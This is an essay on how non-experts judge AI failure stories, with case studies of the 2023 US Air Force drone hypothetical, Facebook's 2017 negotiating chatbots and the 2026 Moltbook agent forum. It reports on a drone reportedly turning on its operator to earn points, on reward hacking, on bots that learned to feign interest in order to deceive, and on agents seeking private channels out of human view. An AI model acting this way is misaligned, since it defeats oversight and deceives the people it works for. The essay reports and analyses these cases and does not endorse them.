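# How non-experts judge the plausibility of AI failure stories

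## What judging an AI failure story involves

An AI failure story is a report, true or false, that an AI system has done something harmful, deceptive or out of control. A warning is a claim that AI may cause serious harm in the future. Both reach many non-experts (people without training or work experience in AI), who cannot check the technical claim and must judge it by other signs. In September 2026, for example, millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

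People later debunk some failure stories by showing publicly that the event was invented, misreported or hypothetical. It is unclear whether this makes audiences more likely to dismiss the next credible warning or more likely to believe it. The effect depends largely on what they were judging when they heard the story.

### Four separate judgements

A person who hears a failure story can ask whether the event happened, whether such an event could happen, how likely serious harm is, and whether anyone should do anything about it. In one invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to assign beds. After managers decide to replace it, the agent copies itself to another computer overnight and deletes the log.

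A nurse reads this and does not believe it, because the article names no hospital. But she thinks it could happen, since the software on her own ward has done things nobody asked for. She considers serious harm unlikely, because staff could assign beds by hand for a few days. She still wants inspectors to look at such systems, because an inspection costs little. Her views are logically consistent, and so are her brother's. He believes the whole story and expects much worse to follow, but he wants no new rules, because he thinks other countries would ignore them.

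If the event happened, then such an event can happen, but the reverse does not hold. Proof that the hospital story was false therefore gives the nurse no reason to change her mind about what agents can do, unless her view rested only on that story. Plausibility means how possible or likely a person thinks such an event is, as distinct from whether this report is true, so a correction can convince someone that a report is false without changing how plausible they find such an event.

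Surveys suggest that people do make these judgements separately. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). I think most pollsters would agree that the title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who ranks prices and health care first may still want strict rules for AI.

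Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar separation in Germany. They showed each of 1,100 people 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and asked how likely, risky, useful and good or bad each development was. Across the statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how good or bad people rated them. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to that rating (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Criminal misuse of AI was the second most expected development and the most disliked. With only 71 statements, the researchers could have missed a weak link, and people who call a development bad may not want anyone to act on it. Still, we can evidently infer little about how a person feels about a development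 from whether they expect it.

### Why non-experts rely on cues

The nurse cannot inspect the hospital's computers, and would not know what to look for if she could. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem and traced it back to Plato, who asked whether an ordinary man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman argued that a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind, contrary to what some philosophers have concluded, because facts about a speaker are evidence. If a stranger states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, you have more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is nine years old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the description until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing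 a blindfold.

Judging testimony is harder when two experts contradict each other. A general rule of believing what people say doesn't help, since a novice cannot believe both. The novice can still compare the arguments each side offers, see which side other experts take, and look at credentials, interests and track records. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) writes that laypeople "mostly judge what to believe by judging whom to believe". She is optimistic that people with an ordinary education can do this well, and advises them to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree.

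Deferring to experts is difficult on AI because they disagree. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public and found that the experts thought AI developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial. Whether a reader feels reassured depends on whether they defer to that group or to the researchers who give double-digit odds of catastrophe.

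So people fall back on cues, which are features of a story, its source or its setting that they use to judge whether to believe it. Seven cues may matter for AI failure stories, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Judging an AI failure story partly involves considering who is telling it and what they gain. A speaker's credibility depends on how expert and how honest the audience thinks they are, and people who speak about AI often rate higher on one than on the other. An engineer at an AI company knows the system better than a journalist does, but may own shares in the company, which gives the audience a reason to doubt the engineer's honesty.

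A concrete story has names, dates, places and a sequence of events that a reader can picture. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a test in which added detail did little to raise concern. In October 2025, 403 people in the US rated 16 concerns about AI. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each, and half also saw a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance. Concrete detail may have more effect on whether people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, mobilise people better than talk of catastrophe.

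Resemblance to fiction could make a failure story seem more or less plausible, because a familiar plot is easy to imagine but also easy to dismiss as something from a film. Some readers will already have such images in mind, since a quarter of respondents in a British survey that Brauner and colleagues cite associated AI primarily with robots. Learning that the event was a test can also have either effect, because some readers will dismiss an experiment and others will take it as a preview of real failures.

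People tend to think worse of a machine when it makes a mistake that a human wouldn't. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI system try to spot people near railway tracks. They lowered their ratings by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would have spotted the person easily. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) similarly reports that people saw decision aids as more accurate and useful when the aids erred only where humans also erred. But these participants had seen the mistakes themselves. Someone reading about a bizarre mistake might instead conclude that the reporter got it wrong.

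The last two cues are the audience's own politics and experience of AI. People may go by what their political side believes. This is a particular worry in the situation De Cruz (2020) describes in *Believing to belong*, where non-experts meet scientific disagreement on a polarised subject and cannot evaluate what the experts tell them. On AI, this cue looked weak in late 2025. Travis M. found that political leaning did not predict overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and bias. The evidence on personal experience is mixed. In the German survey, people who reported more familiarity and skill with AI saw somewhat less risk in it, while in the American one, self-rated knowledge had no detectable relation to concern. The two surveys used different measures in different countries, and neither can show whether using AI changes people's minds or whether people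 who worry less about AI use it more.

### How researchers study these judgements

An opinion poll puts fixed questions to a sample that resembles the population. It shows how common an answer is but not why people gave it, and a different question can produce a different answer. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated from the replies that 9% of the public would name AI. When the pollster YouGov had offered people a list the year before, about 17% picked AI or robots. But climate change scored lower with a list (38%) than without one (58%). Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of extinction by AI until they see it written down, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly. The percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

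Vague terms also make answers harder to interpret. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts asked how likely advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", and one reader objected that "substantially disempowered" had no clear meaning. Summary figures can also obscure differences between respondents. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 1% and the median was around 15%, so a journalist could honestly quote either. To avoid confusing different judgements, some researchers ask about each one separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), for example, has separate questions on worry, on support for further development and on whether benefits outweigh risks.

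In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. Any difference between the groups must then come from the text or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues used this method to test the complaint that human-like wording misleads the public. They analysed answers from 815 people in the US who had read seven or eight pages about AI. Some versions referred to how AI models "think", while others covered the same material in mechanical terms. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

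Another 97 people in the same study read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. This result is less certain than the one about wording because Hou and colleagues compared these readers with their own earlier answers, not with another group. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of that drop. The change in readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the measure closest to a failure story, was inconclusive.

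Even well-run experiments test people under unusual conditions. Hou and colleagues paid people to read and excluded those who failed a comprehension test. Few people read headlines under those conditions, and an effect measured minutes later may not last. Studies without random groups have the more basic problem of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, covers people who had chosen to attend a Harvard book talk.

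In surveys with coded open answers, people explain their views in their own words, and researchers sort the replies into themes and count them. Rethink Priorities had a language model do the first sorting of its extinction answers, then checked the results by hand. This method reveals reasons that pollsters didn't think to list, but it cannot establish that those reasons caused people's judgments. Someone who distrusts technology companies may write that machines are not conscious because that sounds like a better argument, and may believe it while writing. To learn whether distrust of the speaker was the real cause, a researcher has to change the speaker, keep the story the same and see whether belief changes.

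Studies of online posts capture reactions as they happen, unprompted by a researcher. One analysis of Chinese social media, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that critics of medical AI mostly complained of immature technology and distrusted the companies. But people who post are not a representative sample of the public, and these studies miss readers who doubt a story without posting about it. People may also share a story as a joke, without believing it.

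### Four kinds of story, and what may follow a debunking

The hospital story could have come about in four ways. It could be entirely invented. It could be misreported or hypothetical, with a reporter writing up a manager's conference speculation about what such an agent might do as something it had done. It could be a true account of a test, in which the agent did copy itself, but inside a made-up hospital that researchers had built to see how it would behave. Or it could have happened at a working hospital.

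Debunking is appropriate for invented, misreported or hypothetical stories, but staged tests are harder to classify. A reader who learns that the hospital in a test did not exist may dismiss the story as invented, although the test did show that the agent could copy itself under those conditions. The test does not show how often an agent would do so in ordinary use.

Psychologists have described several ways in which false stories, or warnings about them, can affect what people believe afterwards. One is the continued influence effect, in which a corrected claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted the correction. For example, the nurse's brother might agree that the hospital never existed and still cite runaway agents when his own clinic proposes to buy an AI agent.

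Inoculation means building people's resistance to a message by first showing them a weak or refuted version of it. Someone who has watched a reporter refute the hospital story may have counterarguments ready when they hear a better-supported story.

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people believe warnings less, or respond to them less, because earlier ones proved false. It can occur whether or not they have learned a counterargument.

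The tainted truth effect occurs when a warning that information may be false makes people believe accurate information less. A warning about fake AI stories could make readers doubt a true report from a hospital, even if they had never seen a fake one.

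## The Air Force drone that did not kill its operator

In late May 2023 a US Air Force officer told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator. News outlets in several countries repeated the story on 1 June. On 2 June the officer said that the Air Force had never run the simulation. People had mistaken a hypothetical story for a real test.

### From a talk to a headline

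Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's Chief of AI Test and Operations, spoke at a summit on air combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society held on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a very long article by two of the Society's journalists, Robinson and Bridgewater, covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humanity.

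In the story as reported, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had to approve each strike. The drone earned points for every site it destroyed. Sometimes the operator refused, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send it orders.

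The summary appeared on 26 May, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed it for five days, according to the timeline in Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*. On 31 May people began posting screenshots of the drone passage, and many of them left out that it described a simulation. The news media picked it up the next day. A report by the technology site Vice drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, Channel 4 found, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines.

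Insider also asked the Air Force for confirmation. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson, replied that the service had conducted no such simulation and that the colonel's comments had been taken out of context. On 2 June the Society reported, in a notice added to its article, that Hamilton had told its staff he "mis-spoke".

| | Summary of 26 May | Correction of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| What was it? | "one simulated test" | a hypothetical "thought experiment" |
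| Who was behind it? | "We were training it in simulation" | someone "from outside the military" |
| What did the drone do? | "It killed the operator" | nothing: "We've never run that experiment" |
| Could it happen? | AI finds "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal" | "this is a plausible outcome" |

"Mis-spoke" is an odd word for a story that Hamilton told in the first person, over several connected sentences and in two parts. One innocent explanation is that he used "simulation" loosely and his audience took it literally. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the trade publication DefenseScoop that he had assumed from the start that Hamilton meant a group of people around a table working through a "what if". But Hamilton has not explained where the thought experiment came from, and *The US Air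 Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports that Full Fact could not find out.

### What made it easy to believe

Readers knew Hamilton's name, his rank and that his job was testing AI for the Air Force. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base, as Navy Times noted, and worked on self-flying F-16 fighters. He appeared highly qualified, and he seemed honest because the story embarrassed his own service and he had no obvious reason to make it up.

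At least one person drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *Air Force denies running simulation where AI drone "killed" its operator* (2023) quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who claimed to have known the story was false, because the military would never announce that an expensive weapon it was developing was no good.

The military setting also made the story easier to believe. Armed forces keep their tests secret, so nobody expected to see data or to have heard of this test before. Secrecy also weakened the denial. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reported Stefanek's statement but added that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin. That was reasonable on 2 June, before Hamilton corrected himself, but the same argument can be used against an official denial of any story about a secret programme.

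The plot also made the story plausible. Each step follows from the one before, and the motive is simple, because the operator keeps the drone from earning points. The trainers' failed fix makes the story sound more like research, since it implies that they ran the test, changed something and ran it again. In the American survey by Travis M., added detail did little to raise concern about AI, but those details described general risks, and respondents weren't judging whether a particular event had happened.

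Experts saw gaps in the same story. For a drone to learn this behaviour by collecting points, someone would have had to build a simulation in which it could hit the operator, fire without permission, and still earn points for an unauthorised strike. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of blocking such attacks altogether. Specialists in defence and AI were "very sceptical", according to the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. One of them, the aerospace engineer Steve Wright, explained that engineers add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first as soon as it does something strange.

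A non-expert could hardly have come up with these objections, but they could have asked whether anyone other than Hamilton had described the test. On 1 June, nobody else had. Dozens of outlets carried the story, which may have looked like confirmation, but they all relied on the same few paragraphs.

The specialists interviewed for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* believed the story's timing also mattered. That same week, leading AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, thought that a year earlier the drone story might have interested only "a few niche communities".

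### A correction that kept the claim

Hamilton withdrew the event but, in the same sentence, stood by its lesson, saying that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. Exposing an invented quotation, by contrast, usually leaves nothing to believe. The Society's notice went further than Hamilton and described the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". "Likely" is a stronger claim than "plausible", and the notice gave no figures for either. Later that year, Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, told readers both that the Air Force had denied the event and that Hamilton had not ruled it out.

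A simulation result would have been evidence about what such a system does, at least under the conditions of the test. An officer's opinion about what it might do is weaker evidence. Readers who had become more worried because of the reported test should therefore have become somewhat less worried on 2 June, though perhaps still more worried than before the report, since they now had an informed person's opinion. They could easily have skipped that adjustment, because "It didn't happen, but it could" sounds like permission to keep believing whatever they believed on 1 June.

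Not all specialists shared Hamilton's opinion. Shanahan complained that people who distrusted the military had disregarded the retraction on the grounds that "it could have happened". He said it could not have happened in the way described. Scharre took a position in between. He said that AI systems that learn from rewards often do surprising things, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on whoever controls them. More often they follow instructions too literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring. His favourite example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose.

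Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is well documented. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects real cases, concludes that systems told to maximise a fixed objective often satisfy the task as their designers defined it but not as they intended it. It adds that most experienced developers now expect loopholes in almost any scoring rule. The first half of Hamilton's story, in which a drone chases points in a way its trainers did not want, is therefore ordinary. The collection gives much less support to the second half, in which the drone works out that the refusals come from its operator and that killing the operator would stop them.

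Safety researchers often invent cases like this to explain a risk. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes an example, labeled "Scenario", of a weapon that is given the task of reducing the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and starts attacking building sites and firework displays. If Hamilton's drone story had carried the same label, it would probably have remained a teaching example for people who work on weapons.

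Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, even found the corrected story reassuring. He told DefenseScoop that it showed the department was thinking about safety early and "should increase confidence" in its use of AI. A reader could accept the same correction and still worry about military AI.

The case is an awkward test of whether debunking a scare makes people dismiss the next warning, because the public learned from the correction that a piece of evidence did not exist, not that the fear was mistaken. Someone who still thinks that a drone might attack its operator isn't necessarily showing the continued influence effect that psychologists have produced in experiments, since Hamilton thinks so too. The effect would be clearer in someone who knows about the correction and still reasons as if the Air Force had seen such an attack happen.

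### Fact-checks, headlines and jokes

Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, rated the claim that a drone had killed its operator and taken out a tower "False". Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, reached the same verdict for Lead Stories. Full Fact and Channel 4 were slightly more cautious. Neither found evidence for this simulation, but both noted that they could not check every simulation the US military might have run. None of the four fact-checkers gave a verdict on whether such a thing could happen, although Tuquero reported that Hamilton thought it could.

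Vice changed the headline of *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* three times in under eleven hours, according to the log at the foot of the article. On the evening of 1 June the editors put quotation marks around "Kills" and made it clearer that no real person had died. Shortly before one in the morning they added the Air Force's denial, and at half past seven they added Hamilton's statement that he had misspoken. Readers could have wrongly thought that a man had died or that a simulation had taken place. The first change dealt only with the death, so anyone who saw only that version would have felt properly corrected while still believing that the simulation had happened.

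Other outlets handled the story differently. The BBC's headline led with the denial. The War Zone rewrote its headline, but the article's web address still contains the old wording, in which the drone "went full Terminator". Task & Purpose kept its headline, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, even after updating the article on 2 June, and the denial appears most of the way down the page.

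Some writers passed on the correction in a tone that invited doubt. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone Didn't Try to Kill* described Hamilton as "backtracking". Boing Boing's *USAF colonel changes his story about simulated AI drone murder* (2023) accepted that there had been no simulation, but offered to preserve his original quotations for future historians, from "before the AI drones got to him". In the pilots' forum thread *Skynet becomes selfware 2023* (2023), one member posted a mock denial as a hostage begging for his family's release. These people should not be counted as believers, because someone who doesn't suspect a cover-up can still find a joke about one funny, and the forum's members include professional pilots.

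The uncorrected story kept circulating for a while. Dillard found an Instagram post on 6 June that still showed a screenshot of Vice's first headline, which Vice's later edits could not change. Sandboxx reported a few weeks later that people were still presenting the story as fact on TikTok and YouTube and that most of the audience had ignored the correction, but it gave no counts. The evidence for 2024 to 2026 is thin. Task & Purpose's headline could still mislead someone who finds it in a search, but it dates from 2023 and is not a new retelling. By contrast, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the drone passage on his blog on 1 June and later inserted an update explaining that it was a thought experiment (Willison, 2023). Both were still there in late November 2026.

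Nobody measured what people believed before the story spread, while it was spreading or after the correction. Share counts show only that the story got attention, and nobody knows how many people who saw it also saw the correction. Even a poll in mid-June 2023 would have had trouble isolating the story's effect, because the extinction statement had made news the same week as the story. Shanahan's claim that the retraction "didn't matter" to some people is therefore an impression, though he may well be right.

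### Skynet and the role of fiction

Social media was "awash" in references to Skynet, in Stratton and Kehrt's word. The Western Journal's *Skynet* put the name at the front of its headline, and OutKick's *AI Military Drone 'Kills' Human Operator During Test, Signals Major Issue* called the event a nightmare "right out of" *Terminator*. The Society's own article had put Skynet in its heading and compared the drone to a science fiction thriller, so many posters may have been repeating what they had just read. Their references therefore don't show that they believed the story because they had seen the film. Doubters also referred to the films. Wright, asked for his view of the story, joked that he had "always been a fan of the Terminator films".

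Specialists tend to assume that fiction strongly influences how the public sees AI. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the biggest influence, and *The Terminator* was their most common example. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this idea in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they describe on the politics site Good Authority.

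The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied the wording to see whether people objected more to "killer robots" than to "autonomous weapons".

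Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a detectable difference. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban such weapons stayed the same whether or not the question called them killer robots. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found much later that human-like wording for AI had little effect on their readers. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

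The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched, so the link between viewing and opposition may reflect the kind of person who becomes a fan. The extra effect of question order among fans is better evidence because the order was random, though it rests on a small part of the sample.

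The null results have limits too. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the researchers could rule out chance on a yes-or-no question only if the halves differed by about six percentage points or more, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Reminding people of films may also do little when nearly everyone already knows the plot of *The Terminator*. If both halves had the killer robot in mind from the start, comparing them would not reveal its influence.

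Other research suggests that fiction may make machines familiar without always making people fear them. In several American surveys since 2018, people who watch more science fiction have been more supportive of new technologies, including AI. In an experiment that predates Young and Carpenter's paper, psychologists found that people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than people who watched a different film.

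None of these studies asked whether people would believe a report. Young and Carpenter measured opposition to a type of weapon, and a person can oppose autonomous weapons while thinking that Hamilton's story was nonsense. Researchers could test whether resemblance to a film makes a failure story more believable by writing two equally detailed reports about the same drone, attributed to the same colonel. The drone would kill its operator in one report and, in the other, exploit its scoring rule in a dull way unlike a film plot, as the Tetris program did. The researchers would then ask readers separately whether the event had happened and whether it could happen.

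## Chatbots said to be plotting in private: Facebook in 2017 and Moltbook in 2026

The drone story came from one officer's talk, and he could withdraw it himself, but two other stories grew out of text that computers had produced. In 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down its chatbots for inventing a secret language. In early 2026, people shared screenshots of AI agents on a new social network, Moltbook, apparently looking for ways to talk without humans reading. Both stories involved real systems, but the reports portrayed the software as wanting to hide, and there was little evidence for that.

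### Haggling over hats

In June 2017, weeks before the headlines, *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described Facebook's chatbots, which bargained over books, hats and balls. Two bargainers had to divide five to seven objects. Each object was worth a different number of points to each side, neither side could see the other's values, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

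The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people they had paid online. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a copy of itself using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

The reward depended on the deal, not the English, so when training changed both copies, they could drift together towards any wording that led to good deals. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else." Lewis and colleagues held one copy fixed because changing both "led to divergence from human language". They also kept returning to the human examples during training.

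The researchers had noticed the drift, worked around it and published the fix before most people heard of it. Mike Lewis later said that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", according to The Independent. A Facebook spokesperson said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the private language was not what the team had set out to study and was interfering with the experiment.

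The paper also reported behavior that sounds more sinister. The programs sometimes feigned interest in an object that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The Independent mentioned this, but the headlines that went viral were about the language. Perhaps the language drew more attention because nobody could read it, which let readers imagine it meant anything, whereas a bluff over a hat is easy to understand.

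### The panic that the headlines added

The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) reported on 1 August that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

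The headlines about Facebook's chatbots were partly true. The programs had drifted into a shorthand, and the researchers had put a stop to it. Even The Independent, while explaining that nobody had panicked, wrote that the company "chose to shut down the chats". But the headlines got the motive wrong, and non-experts rely heavily on the motive when they judge such a story. Frightened engineers are much easier for them to understand than a line of garbled text, and fear among the people who built a system is a kind of expert testimony. In this case, journalists had made up that fear.

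Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, quickly criticised the coverage in a post on 31 July, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI after bots invent own* (2017). Newslaundry pointed out that the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots and that such languages were nothing new. The second point corrects the story but isn't entirely comforting, because programs trained together do sometimes develop codes that people struggle to read. Kahn cites OpenAI research, also published in 2017, in which agents developed a simple language for coordinating on tasks.

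### What the agents on Moltbook did

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It is a discussion site like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, while humans just read. An agent's owner writes a file describing its personality and connects the agent to the site through OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. OpenClaw then prompts the agent every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. Moltbook's instructions to agents suggested topics, including life as an AI and "something you helped your human with today".

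Within days, Moltbook had posts about machine consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans, the end of humanity and private communication channels. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but later called it a "dumpster fire" (Fortune, 2026).

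Much of the rest of Moltbook was duller. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early selection of posts, includes one by an agent that called its forgetfulness "embarrassing" and had registered a second account after forgetting the first. Outsiders mostly saw posts that were already popular. One study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of the upvotes.

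The agents also hardly conversed, which they would need to do to plot together. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed the site's first two weeks and found that about 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time. These figures are rough because Li had complete threads for only 12% of all comments.

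### How much of it people wrote

A person could type a post and pass it off as an agent's, tell an agent what to write about, or set an agent up and leave it alone. People often lumped these together as "human involvement", though they imply very different things about what the agents could do by themselves.

Posts on Moltbook were easy to forge. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a database that anyone could read and change. Outsiders could post as any agent and rewrite existing posts, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. None of this proves that a person faked any particular post, and someone with 88 agents probably didn't dictate what each one posted.

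Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents, so the site already had the kind of private channel that commentators worried agents might want. The channel was unencrypted, and some of the messages contained access keys for other services.

There is better evidence about a few famous posts. Li notes that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to marketing accounts or found that they showed posts that didn't exist. Kahn reports that, of the three most viral screenshots about private communication, two led to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that had never been on the site. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found that a human had written the post Karpathy shared. Peter Girnus said he had written it in 20 minutes, and Complex repeated his claim without confirming it.

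Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents across the whole site were running by themselves and which were prompted by humans. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a human who steps in should disrupt them. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so a result near 0 means evenly spaced posts. Li treated anything below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running by itself and anything above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, 55% scored above 1 and 30% fell in between. Li also checked who had first posted on six well-known topics, and how far each topic declined after the site went offline and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

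| Topic | Timing of first poster | Decline after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Crustacean religion | irregular | 2.9-fold | human |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | human |
| "My human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
| Secret language | unknown | 1.6-fold | mixed |

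This is the most thorough attempt so far, but its evidence does not fully support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against. The 15% figure may well be too low, because an agent that wakes every four hours but posts only some of those times will look irregular without any human help, and more so if its owner switches the computer off at night.

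The declines don't show which topics came from people either. "My human" fell further than three of the topics that Li attributes to people, although Li attributes that phrase to the site's own suggestions. Li also contradicts an earlier account of the restart, writing in one place that the agents run by humans came back first and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. The only topic on which Li reached no clear verdict was the secret language, which produced some of the most alarming headlines.

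Owners' accounts suggest that they often steered their agents but less often dictated their posts. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners, of whom 50 had changed their agent's set-up, about two-thirds of them at least weekly. In separate interviews, one owner described talking to his agent at length about books that had influenced him ("I gave my agent a library card") and then waiting to see whether it would come up with an original thought. Another "didn't really care too much" what his agent posted, as long as it earned points on the site. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, months after the viral week, so ordinary owners in January may have intervened less, or differently.

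Some corrections therefore overstated how much humans controlled the agents. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, from a company that builds agent systems, as saying that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But owners didn't have to approve each post, and an agent running on a schedule could write things its owner had never thought of.

An agent might ask for a private channel without any prompting, Kahn explains, because a language model produces text that is likely in its setting, and requests for privacy are likely on a forum for bots. The models had learned from science fiction, from humans asking to move to private messages and, Batra suspected, from coverage of the Facebook experiment. "At this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," Batra said. The explanation is sensible, though nobody has tested it on the posts themselves.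 Kahn also points out that it isn't fully reassuring, because OpenClaw agents can act on their owners' computers, and an agent that merely imitates a plot could still do damage.

### Opposite lessons from one debunking

No single person could retract the Moltbook story the way Colonel Hamilton had retracted the drone story. Wiz corrected the number of participants, Stewart corrected some screenshots, and MIT Technology Review corrected the post that Karpathy had shared. A reader could easily have seen one correction and missed the others.

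People who accepted the corrections also drew different conclusions from them. Business Today quotes a commentator named Sen, who listed the human-written posts and then told readers worried about AI taking over the world within a few years, "please don't". Sen added that AI companies encourage the idea because it raises their value. Whatever the merits of that argument, a forged post on Moltbook is not evidence about what more capable systems will do.

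Stewart, by contrast, works for an institute that campaigns on the danger of human extinction from AI, and he debunked a story that might have helped its cause. Batra also rejected a failure story without dismissing the risk of AI. He thought people had read intentions into Moltbook as they had into his own chatbots, but he told Kahn that future agents that keep learning together might develop codes that humans would struggle to monitor.

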